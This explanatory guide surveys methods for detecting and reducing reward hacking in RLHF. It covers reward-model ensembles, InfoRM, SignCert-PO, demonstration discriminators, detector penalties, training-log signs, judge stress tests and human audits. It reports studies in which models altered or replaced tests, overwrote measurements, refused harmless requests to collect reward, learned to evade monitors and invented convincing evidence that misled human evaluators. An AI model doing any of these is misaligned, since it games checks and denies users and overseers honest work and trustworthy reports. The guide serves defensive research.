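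Later comparisons gave mixed results. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, ensembles generally did better than a single ordinary reward model, as judged by GPT-4. Of the three rules, taking the lowest score worked best for Llama 2, and taking the mean worked best for Mistral. Ono and colleagues tested the variance rule with three smaller reward models, to keep the total size comparable. On one summarisation task, training with this rule left the policy worse than before. Three reward models are therefore not necessarily safer than one good one.

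### Features inside the reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* tries to stop the reward model from learning irrelevant features. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each output into a small set of noisy features S and computes the reward from those. Training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − λ × I(X; S | Y)

where X is the pair of outputs, Y is the human choice, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards features that predict the choice. The second charges for any other detail about the outputs. In practice, the researchers maximise the usual Bradley–Terry log-probability of the human choice, minus λ times the KL divergence of each output's features from a standard normal distribution.

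They then found that gamed outputs lay far from the starting policy's outputs in this feature space, and added a penalty for that distance:

r(y) − γ × √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the vector of the output's features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features of the starting policy's outputs. The square root measures distance from the mean in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between features. An output that is 3 standard deviations from the mean on one feature and 4 on an uncorrelated one has a distance of 5. Unlike KL, this penalty lets the wording change freely as long as the features stay in the usual range.

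The table compares InfoRM with the distance penalty to InfoRM with a KL penalty and to InfoRM with no penalty. The first figure is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the distance-penalty version, and the second is the percentage on which it preferred the other version. The rest were ties.

| Base model | Compared with | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
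| Llama 2 | KL penalty | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama 2 | No penalty | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 |
| Mistral | KL penalty | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Mistral | No penalty | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 |

The KL penalty apparently reduced helpfulness a lot, since the distance penalty beat it easily on helpfulness prompts but only narrowly beat training with no penalty. On harmlessness, training with no penalty did worse than training with the KL penalty. These results rely on GPT-4's preferences and on reward models trained on large public sets of comparisons.

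When labels are few, InfoRM's compression may not remove accidental patterns. If bulleted answers won by luck, as in the earlier example, bullet points help predict the human choices, so InfoRM's training objective favors keeping them.

### Re-weighting updates that could easily reverse

Ono and colleagues change how much each output contributes to training, without changing the reward model. A small error in the reward matters most when it puts an output on the wrong side of its group's average, because that reverses the direction of that output's update.

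Their method, SignCert-PO, uses the fact that many reward models compute the final score as a weighted sum of features, w·h. Let A be an output's reward minus the group average, and let d be the distance between its features and the group's average features. Changing the weights w by a vector of length ε changes A by at most ε × d. The smallest change that can reverse the update is therefore

Δ = |A| / d

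and the method replaces A with its worst value within ε:

A × (1 − ε/Δ)

Suppose two outputs both have A = 0.5, but one has ordinary features (d = 1) and the other has unusual ones (d = 5). Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first gets a weight of 0.6 and contributes 0.3. The second gets a weight of −1 and contributes −0.5, so training makes it less likely even though its reward was above average.

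The same rule raises the probability of an unusual output that scores slightly below average. Ono and colleagues choose a new ε for each batch, and a setting used in several of their tests reverses the updates for 40% of outputs. Some of those reversals must discard correct information.

Larger reward models supplied the gold reward in their tests. The figures are the percentages of outputs that beat a human-written reference, with standard deviations over three training runs where available:

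| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 ± 0.2 | 27.3 ± 0.3 | 37.8 ± 0.7 |
| Ordinary training with a KL penalty | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 26.9 ± 5.1 |
| Ensemble with the variance rule | 6.1 ± 3.6 | 59.6 ± 5.3 | 38.3 (one run) |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 66.0 ± 1.9 | 48.6 ± 2.1 |

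On the smallest model, SignCert-PO's gain is far larger than the spread between runs. Its gold reward exceeded the highest that ordinary training reached at any point, so ordinary training with perfect early stopping would not have matched it. On Qwen summaries, SignCert-PO made no difference, while another method, which changes how the reward model is trained, reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a very weak one, the gold reward collapsed with or without re-weighting.

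The advantage was greatest with the fewest comparisons, which is encouraging when labels are few, but even the smallest set had 116,000. The researchers also used the gold reward to choose each method's settings. The method detects only fragile judgements, so if a reward model scores padded answers much higher than others, Δ can be large and the padding keeps nearly all its weight.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a penalty on large gradients, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. The gradient penalty clearly beat a KL penalty when the reward model was weak, but periodically resetting the reference policy worked slightly better with the strongest reward model.

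### Human examples

Human-written outputs can supply information that is missing from both the automatic check and the ratings. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs. The reward is

(1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration. Both models keep training, so the discriminator can respond to new habits in the policy.

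The main test of reward hacking was an arithmetic game in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution file and a test file, and could pass by altering the tests. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than from people, and 10% of them altered the tests.

Under ordinary training, the model soon stopped doing the arithmetic. The hacking rate stayed above 96% at all three KL penalty strengths the researchers tried, including zero. With the discriminator, the hacking rate rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty failed because a hacked answer reuses most of the wording of an honest one, so token by token it looks close to the starting policy's output.

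A short calculation shows how imperfect demonstrations can still help. An ideal discriminator gives a reward of D = ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ is how often a feature appears in the demonstrations and π is how often it appears in the policy's passing outputs. If 10% of the demonstrations and 90% of those outputs have altered tests, a hack gets a reward of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.10, and an honest pass gets 0.90. Even if honest attempts pass only a fifth of the time, their average reward is 0.18, which is still higher than the hack's. This doesn't explain why hacking fell as low as 1%, because an ideal discriminator stops penalising hacks once they are as rare in the policy's passing outputs as in the demonstrations. Perhaps the model's hacks differed visibly from o4-mini's, or the model seldom tried them again after the first correction.

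When the researchers added the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them, a hack that the discriminator had detected could still earn points for passing the check.

The method also improved aspects of quality that the checks did not measure. In a program-repair task with 22,000 human fixes, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed about as small as people's, whereas ordinary training taught the model to rewrite the code from scratch. In story writing, imitation did slightly worse than ordinary training in comparisons with human stories, but more than half of the stories from ordinary training had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

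A discriminator can learn to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs by the wrong feature. When given whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's story lengths swung widely during training. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead worked better. With only a few hundred demonstrations, the discriminator might memorise them and treat every other output as the policy's. Damani and colleagues leave small sets of demonstrations to future work.

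### A comparison in one coding environment

A published comparison tested a more direct way to make errors less rewarding. A detector flags suspicious outputs, and training either subtracts points from them (a penalty) or leaves them out of the update (screening). Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems for 200 steps. The prompt named the function that ran the tests, so a solution could replace the tests by defining its own function with that name. The model did or attempted this in 0.09% of answers before training, but typically discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps.

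The researchers ran each intervention with three random seeds and measured hacking on new problems:

| Intervention | Detector | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | About 79% on average |
| Penalty | Perfect | About 0% |
| Screening | Perfect | 0.9% |
| Penalty | Correct 90% of the time | 15% on average, with one run badly affected |
| Penalty | Classifier on the model's activations | 0% |
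| Screening | Classifier on the model's activations | One run affected |
| Penalty | AI judge | No run above 20% |
| Screening | AI judge | Two of three runs affected |
| Instruction that presents the hack as acceptable during training | None | Low in some runs, nearly complete in others |

Most runs ended with either almost no hacked answers or 40% to 60% of answers hacked. One run at 45% and two near zero would average 15%, a rate that none of them had. Three runs without hacking are also weak evidence of safety. If a third of all runs produced hacking, three in a row would still be clean about 30% of the time.

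In the run that failed under the 90% detector, the penalty for a detected hack was too small. A correct solution earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. With a penalty of 3, a hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, while an honest failure earned 0.5, so the model still gained by hacking problems it couldn't solve. If a detector catches a share *a* of hacks, the penalty must exceed the reward for success divided by *a*, which here is 3/0.9, or about 3.3. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from any honest solution that the detector flagged.

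With the AI judge, which was right only about half the time during training, both interventions noticeably reduced how well the model learned to program. With a perfect detector, the model learned slightly more than it did in an environment without the loophole. The activation classifier was only 80% accurate during the penalty runs, but it prevented hacking better than a detector that was 90% accurate and made random mistakes. A detector's effectiveness evidently depends on which outputs it misses as well as how many, and a policy may learn to produce the outputs it misses.

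### Choosing a method for a small budget

| Method | Extra human work | Useful learning it gives up | When it suits a small budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | None | Large changes of any kind | As a default, with human checks during training |
| χ² penalty | About 100 ratings to estimate r | Good outputs that were rare before training | Tasks with many steps, or choices among short answers |
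| Lowest score of several reward models | None if they share labels | Good outputs unfamiliar to any one model | When the models learned from different sources |
| InfoRM with distance penalty | None beyond the comparisons | Good outputs with unusual features | Uncertain, since the tests used large comparison sets |
| SignCert-PO | None | Correct updates that look fragile | When the reward model is weak and its final layer is accessible |
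| Discriminator | Thousands of demonstrations in the published tests | Good outputs unlike the demonstrations | When people have already written the examples |
| Penalty from a detector | Known examples of the hack | Honest outputs flagged by mistake | When the hack is known and easy to recognise |

The invented company could start with a KL penalty and SignCert-PO, neither of which uses any of its 1,000 judgements. It could also score each answer with its reward model and with an AI judge that has a written rule against padding, put both scores on a common scale, and use the lower one, instead of training three reward models on the same comparisons. Its staff have probably answered thousands of customers already. Those answers could serve as demonstrations for refund questions, where a program can check the amount, even if some of the answers contain mistakes.

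## Noticing gaming while training is under way

Whichever objective the company chooses, its reward will still score some answers too highly, and the policy may learn to exploit these errors before anyone reads its answers. Some of the resulting changes show up in the training logs. Others appear only when someone edits answers and scores them again, or when staff rate new ones.

### Signs in the training logs

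The proxy reward rises whether training is working or the policy is gaming the reward, so developers look for other changes that come with the rise.

| Change while the proxy reward rises | Gaming that could cause it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answers get shorter | Near-empty answers, blanket refusals, skipped reasoning | The policy has dropped padding |
| Answers get longer | Padding, or a mention of every rubric item | Hard questions need more steps |
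| Phrases repeat | Repetition raises a confidence reward | The terms of sale require fixed wording |
| Answers become alike | One template earns a reward on every question | Many customers ask the same thing |
| Entropy falls | The policy settles on an exploit or a wrong answer | It settles on the right answer |
| Two rewards disagree more | The policy exploits one of them | Answers have become more even in quality |

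Entropy can't separate the two causes at all, because it falls by the same amount whether the favoured answer is right or wrong.

The last row is less obvious. Suppose two rewards each equal the true reward plus independent noise of variance 0.5. If the true reward has a variance of 1 across answers, the correlation between the two rewards is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Training that makes weak answers as good as the best ones might cut the true reward's variance to 0.25. The correlation would then fall to 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, even though the model hasn't gamed either reward.

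A developer can also work out how much of a rise in average reward comes with a particular change in the answers. Suppose 80% of answers are short and earn 1 point each, and 20% are long and earn 3, for an average of 1.4. Later in training, only 30% are short, short answers earn 1.1 and long ones 3.1, and the average is 2.5. The shift to long answers accounts for 1.0 of the 1.1 points gained. The long answers may be better, and staff can read some of them to check.

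*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* adds another index, the share of outputs whose features in the reward model are outliers. Like the other signs, it can miss an exploit that looks ordinary. For example, a false promise of a refund can replace a true sentence of the same length without changing anything in the table.

### When proxy gains fall on bad answers

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied these signs in models that answer questions about images. In their main task, the model had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and judged the results with a much larger model, which was also given a reference response.

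Their simplest reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it. On a harmless request, it gave 1.5 points for answering and −1.5 for refusing. If p is the chance that a request is risky, refusing earns more on average when 6p is greater than 3(1 − p), or when p is above one third. The reward also subtracted 0.01 points per word, which lowers the threshold to about 23% when the policy chooses between a 100-word answer and a 10-word refusal. A policy that is unsure about an image therefore earns more by refusing, even when the request is probably harmless.

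The smallest model's proxy reward rose throughout training, but the judge scored its answers 0.98 points lower than the starting model's on a ten-point scale and classed 42.6% of them as hacking. Many were short, nearly identical refusals.

The starting model may already have refused too often, so that 42.6% doesn't show how much of the hacking came from training. To address this, Yao and colleagues also calculate the *newly rewarded failure rate*, the hacking rate among questions where the trained model's answer earns a higher proxy reward than the starting model's. If this rate exceeds the overall hacking rate, hacked answers are overrepresented among those that gained proxy reward. This happened in several of their settings, including at 32 billion parameters.

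Suppose the proxy reward has risen on 40 of 100 questions, and that 20 of those 40 answers and 12 of the other 60 are hacked. The failure rate is then 50% among the newly rewarded answers and 32% overall.

Yao and colleagues conclude from such gaps that training creates new failures. The gaps don't establish this, because the starting model's answer to the same question may also have been bad, and training may only have raised its reward. The gap also shrinks late in training, as answers whose reward has risen come to make up most of the total. If the reward has risen on 95 questions in 100, with a hacking rate of 60% among those and none among the rest, the overall rate is 57%, only three points lower. It is clearer to compare the hacking rate among answers whose reward rose with the rate among those whose reward did not.

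On questions about charts, a reward for correct format alone rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to 1.1 times. Accuracy gained per unit of reward was 0.172, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards based on the answer. Such ratios depend on where the reward's scale starts. If 10 points were added to every score, a rise from 0.2 to 0.94 would become a rise of only 7%. Models also tend to learn a required format before they get better at the task, so a developer should check whether accuracy rises later.

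Including ambiguous requests raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1%. This is unsurprising, because the reward gave 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it. Under another reward, which gave points for naming objects in the image, the hacking rate rose from 27.7% to 36.7%. Even on clear requests, this reward did worse at every model size than the same reward without the object check. A policy can name a knife in the picture and still refuse a harmless question about it. On chart questions, having a model judge the use of the image reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues credit the more reliable check, but the task was also different.

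Average quality can stay stable while individual answers get better or worse. When the reward compared answers with a reference, the 8-billion-parameter model's average quality rose by 0.01 points, but 41.7% of its answers scored lower than the starting model's. Some of these drops are due to chance, because two answers from an unchanged model also differ in quality.

All these quality figures come from an AI judge whose instructions describe needless refusals and short templates as hacking. The judge was well suited to detecting these expected failures, but less suited to detecting others.

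### Editing answers to see what the score responds to

A *stress test* makes a controlled change and checks whether the score moves as it should. Rewording an answer, reordering its points or removing its bullet points should leave the score about the same. Changing "14 days" to "30 days" in an answer about returns should lower the score. The edited answers, like the bad answers written by hand before training, need no ratings. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs such tests by changing an AI judge's instructions and rubric as well as the questions and answers it sees.

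Most such tests make changes that should not matter. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that no judge configuration was robust throughout, and that minor formatting changes and paraphrases caused some of the failures. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rewords the rubric instead of the answer. *EST-PRM* (2026) tests reward models that score each step of a solution, varying the structure of the reasoning while keeping the correctness of the final answer fixed.

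A judge that gives every answer the same verdict would pass all of these. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two rates:

- *invariance*, the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that preserves the substance
- *sensitivity*, the share that change after a small edit that alters it

Researchers tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict, because using a model for this would have meant testing the judges against another model's opinion. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose the cut-off between verdicts so that they could compare all seven at a similar level of invariance.

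As detectors of changed substance, the judges had a false-alarm rate of 5.5% (invariance 0.945) and a detection rate of only about 32% (sensitivity 0.319). They detected when a claim was broadened more often than when it was made more confident. For example, a judge might detect a change from "in this basin" to "in all basins" but miss a change from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". The difference in sensitivity was 0.121, and it was in the same direction for all seven judges. A policy trained against such a judge could make its claims more confident with little risk to its reward.

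*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from games and simulated control tasks. That means the system caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 21.6% of its alarms were false. These figures are for six detectors that look for signs such as extreme scores and unusual sequences of actions, not for the evaluator stress tests in the paper's newer title. Two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which a developer with few labels can't do for every episode.

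If the reward model is fixed, repeating a stress test on the same answers gives the same result every time. The company should run it on new answers at each checkpoint. Suppose a program makes two edits to 50 recent high-scoring answers about returns:

| Edit | Average change in score, start of training | Average change, now |
|---|---|---|
| Remove bullet points | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Replace the correct return period with the old one | −1.2 | −0.3 |

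Bullet points now raise the scores of the assistant's answers more than before, and a false return period lowers them less. The first change may have an innocent explanation, because bullet points help readers more in a long answer. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the second. Staff should still read a few of the edited answers, because a clumsy edit can lower a score by making the text harder to follow.

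### Getting more from the watch set

The stopping rule described earlier spends the 200 judgements of the watch set on comparisons between versions. Those show which version people prefer, but not what share of its answers are good. To follow that share, the company could instead rate 50 random answers at each of four checkpoints. When about 70% of answers are good, the smallest difference between two checkpoints that stands out from chance at the usual 95% level is

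1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.18

or 18 points. Even a true fall of 18 points would show up only about half the time, and the fall would have to be about 26 points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Much of this uncertainty comes from using different questions each time, since one sample may happen to contain harder ones. If staff rate answers to the same 50 questions at every checkpoint, only questions whose rating changes affect the comparison. With D as the share of questions that change, the smallest detectable difference is about

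1.96 × √(D / 50)

If the ratings were unrelated, they would differ on 42% of questions, and the figure would again be 18 points. If only 18% change, it is 12 points. The formula slightly understates the figure for such small numbers. With nine changed ratings, at least eight must be for the worse to pass an exact test, which is a net fall of 14 points. This comparison needs no extra judgements, because the ratings from the first checkpoint serve as the baseline for the other three.

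The fixed questions have to stay out of training, or the assistant may improve only on those questions. Raters may become stricter over the months, so staff should re-rate a few old answers mixed in with the new ones. If staff make three comparisons with the first checkpoint, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is up to a 15% chance of at least one false alarm.

To find uncommon exploits, staff should again rate some of the highest-scoring answers. Suppose an exploit appears in 2% of answers overall, but in 40% of the 1% with the highest reward:

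| Answers that staff rate | Chance of seeing the exploit |
|---|---|
| 10 random | 18% |
| 50 random | 64% |
| 10 from the top 1% | 99% |

The company can therefore rate answers to 40 fixed questions and 10 top-scoring answers at each checkpoint. Reducing the fixed set from 50 to 40 raises the smallest detectable difference from 12 points to 13. The top-scoring answers can't be used to estimate average quality, and some will be bad even without gaming. The company's test of winning answers shows how often they were bad before training.

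Some of the ten could instead be answers whose reward has risen most since training began, which is the group Yao and colleagues examine. If a new answer is bad, staff can compare it with the starting model's answer to the same question to see whether the fault is new.

### Detectors that learn from a small trusted set

Staff can't read 160,000 answers per pass, so the company may want a program to flag suspicious ones. It could train the program on the few answers that people have checked, but these are often the simplest.

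*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for studying *measurement tampering*, which means interfering with several measurements so that a task appears to have succeeded. In one dataset, short Python programs may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check whether the vault's contents are shiny enough, whether they are hard enough, and whether they include the word "Diamond" when printed. A program can steal the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and overwrite the other two checks.

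Each dataset has a *trusted set* of simple cases, in which the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted set*, in which they may be wrong and the detector is never given the true labels. In the trusted set, the diamond is there exactly when all three checks pass. A detector can therefore fit the trusted labels perfectly by learning only whether the checks pass, which is useless for detecting tampering.

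One method trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to distinguish cases where the measurements disagree, which may be failed attempts at tampering, from cases where tampering is ruled out. It then applies the classifier to cases where every measurement indicates success. The researchers scored each method by *AUROC*, here the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random faked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

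| Dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four methods beat simple training on the trusted set |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The disagreement method did best but was far from perfect, and some detectors scored below 0.5 |
| Edited texts | The disagreement method beat simple training but stayed well short of a detector trained on the truth |
| Correctness of Python functions | No method came much closer to a detector trained on the truth |

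The paper's text and its summary table are inconsistent about whether the four methods in the first row came close to a detector trained on the truth. The story dataset is closest to a small labelling budget, with about 420 trusted examples, and some detectors ranked faked successes above real ones on it. The function dataset is closest to ordinary reward hacking, because the task is to tell whether code that passes its tests is correct. Its trusted functions had at most four lines. The researchers constructed all the tampering themselves and did not train a model to tamper.

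Later work relied more on general language models as detectors. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) let coding agents edit test files or write programs that handled only the tested cases. They compared extra hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited test files against human review. An AI judge was very effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six language models as detectors, without any extra training, on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. The best had an AUROC of 0.962. At the same cut-off, false-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. The four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on long tasks involving tools than on the other examples, and the share of hacking they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also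 differ in topic, length and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. The researchers also held out six datasets in turn, and training a detector on the others raised its average AUROC on five of the six. Removing a model's written reasoning improved one detector and weakened another.

A developer with few labels can start with such a model and use the labels to choose its cut-off. If the developer scores 100 answers that staff have approved and flags any new answer at least as suspicious as the fifth most suspicious of them, about 5% of good answers will be flagged. With only 100 answers, the true rate could be from about 2% to 10%.

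Even a low rate produces many false alarms when gaming is rare. Take a detector that catches 90% of exploits and flags 2.2% of good answers:

| Exploits among 160,000 answers | Exploits flagged | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 144 | 3,516 | 4% |
| 10% | 14,400 | 3,168 | 82% |

In the first row, staff would read about 25 flagged answers for each exploit they found, still far fewer than the 1,000 they would have to read if they chose answers at random. The total number of flags is also a useful signal, since it rises nearly fivefold between the rows. A harmless change of style can raise it too, so staff need to read a sample of the flagged answers before acting.

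The company should keep at least one detector out of the reward, so that training doesn't directly teach the assistant to avoid it. This may not be enough, because *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found in preliminary experiments that training against an AI monitor sometimes made a separate deception detector less accurate, and vice versa. Staff can also test the detector on the ten top-scoring answers they rate at each checkpoint. If the detector starts to pass answers that staff call bad, fewer flags no longer mean that gaming has become rarer.

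## Auditing the finished model with few human judgements

When training ends, the invented company still has the 200 judgements in its audit set. The other judgements can't replace them, because the first 600 mostly concern answers that the assistant may no longer give, and the company used the watch set to decide which version to keep.

### Why the chosen version looks better than it is

Suppose the company had rated 40 random answers from each of five versions and kept the version with the best score. Suppose also that 70% of each version's answers are good. Each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, as in the earlier checks of 40 answers. The highest of five independent normal values is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages about 78%, with the extra 8 points due to luck. This is another case of regressional Goodhart, with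 a human score as the proxy.

If staff then rate 200 new answers from the winner, the result averages 70%, because those ratings didn't influence the choice. Real differences between the versions usually make the inflation smaller, but they don't remove it.

The questions should be new too, so the company collects 20,000 that customers asked after training began. The finished assistant answers each question once. Before reading any answers, staff write down what counts as a good answer and what counts as gaming.

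### What a clean audit rules out

If a share p of all answers is gamed, the chance that 200 random answers include none is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 1.49%. So if an audit of 200 random answers finds none that are gamed, the rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, 3 divided by the number of answers is a close approximation of the 95% upper bound.

| Random answers rated | Upper bound if none is gamed | Upper bound if one is gamed |
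|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A rate of 1.5% would still mean about 300 gamed answers among the 20,000.

The bound also holds only if staff recognise gaming when they see it. If they notice only half of the gamed answers, a clean audit puts the rate below 3%.

### Sampling by reward level

Gamed answers tend to have high proxy rewards, so the company may prefer to rate more answers from the top of the range. It then has to weight each band by its share of all answers. Here is one possible result with 200 judgements:

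| Band, by proxy reward | Answers in the band | Rated | Gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 200 | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Next 9% | 1,800 | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Lowest 90% | 18,000 | 100 | 1 (1%) |

The estimated rate is 0.01 × 40% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.2%. The unweighted share, 26 out of 200, is 13%, about six times the estimated rate.

Staff now have 26 gamed answers to study, where 200 random answers would have contained about four. But the overall rate is hardly more certain than before. Its standard error is the square root of the sum, over the bands, of

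(band's share)² × p(1 − p) / (number rated)

which comes to 1.0 percentage points here, the same as for 200 random answers. Nearly all of it comes from the lowest band, where each rated answer stands for 180. The single gamed answer found there contributes 0.9 of the 2.2 points.

The estimate is most precise when the number of answers rated in each band is proportional to the band's share times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the band's rate. With these rates, staff would rate 8 answers from the top band, 44 from the next and 148 from the lowest, and the standard error would fall to 0.9 points. The company doesn't know the rates beforehand, but it can estimate them roughly from its watch set.

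Sampling more from the top also weakens the bound that a clean audit puts on the share of gamed answers. If all 200 answers in the table had been clean, up to 3% of the lowest band, or 2.7% of all answers, could still be gamed. A company that wants the tightest bound should rate random answers, while one that expects to find gaming and wants examples to repair should rate more from the top.

### Correcting an AI judge with human judgements

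An AI judge can score all 20,000 answers in the audit, but its average may be wrong. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data, uses the human judgements to measure the judge's average error and subtract it:

estimate = (judge's average over all N answers) − (average of judge minus person over the n answers that people also judged)

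Suppose the judge passes 82% of the 20,000 answers. Staff judge a random 200 of them without seeing its verdicts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 68% | 2% |
| Person fails | 14% | 16% |

The judge scores 14% of the answers too high and 2% too low, so it overstates quality by 12 points on average. Subtracting 12 points from its score of 82% gives an estimate of 70%.

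The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's verdicts / N)

Each difference is 1, 0 or −1, so the average squared difference is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.12², leaves a variance of 0.1456. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.1456/200 + 0.1476/20,000), or 5.3 points.

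| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 82% | 0.5 points |
| People alone | 70% | 6.4 points |
| Both | 70% | 5.3 points |

The judge's own average looks the most precise but is badly wrong. Combining the judge's scores with the human judgements gives about the same precision as 285 human judgements alone. The saving is useful but modest, and scoring millions more answers with the judge would hardly increase it, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 differences between the human judgements and the judge's scores. A better judge would help more, since this one passes 14 of every 30 answers that people reject.

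Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about the judge's accuracy. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased at any sample size. The company could even use a judge that the assistant has learned to game, because the staff's 200 judgements would measure how much the judge overrates the assistant's answers.

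A poor judge can widen the margin. If this one passed 82% of answers at random, the margin would be 8.3 points, wider than if we ignored the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight λ estimated from the data. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human judgements, and at λ = 1 it is the original method. In the invented case the best weight is about 0.71, which reduces the margin to 5.1 points. For the random judge the best weight is close to zero, so the margin is about the same as with human judgements alone.

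For the method to work, the answers that people judge must come from the same distribution as the rest. If staff judged only high-reward answers, they would measure the automatic judge's error on those answers and apply it to all of them. If the company samples by reward level instead, it should calculate a correction for each band and then weight the corrected estimates. The company also cannot reuse the 12-point correction for its next version, because further training may change which answers fool the judge.

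The judge must also be independent of the audit data. If staff rewrite its instructions after seeing where it disagreed with them, it will agree with them more often on those 200 answers than on new ones, and the correction will be too small. Sometimes a developer has so few labels that the same ones must both train the judge and correct it. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labels into groups, train a model on all but one group, measure its error on the group left out, and repeat this for each group. This method had consistently more statistical power than setting aside a fixed part of the labels for training.

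The interval is also unreliable when disagreements are very rare. If the judge and staff had agreed on all 200 answers, the formula would give a margin of 0.5 points, though they might disagree on up to 1.5% of answers overall. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide other intervals that don't rely on this large-sample approximation.

Staff may also judge smaller units than the company wants to measure, such as single answers when the company cares about whole conversations. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) solves a similar problem for search results, where people label individual documents but the quality score applies to the whole query.

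All these calculations treat the human judgement as the truth.

### When people approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

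The researchers trained the question-answering model against either a reward model built for the task or one built from general human preferences. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

For each task, people judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions, without knowing which model had produced them. The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct judgements.

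| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in difficulty doesn't explain the result. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted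 itself less.

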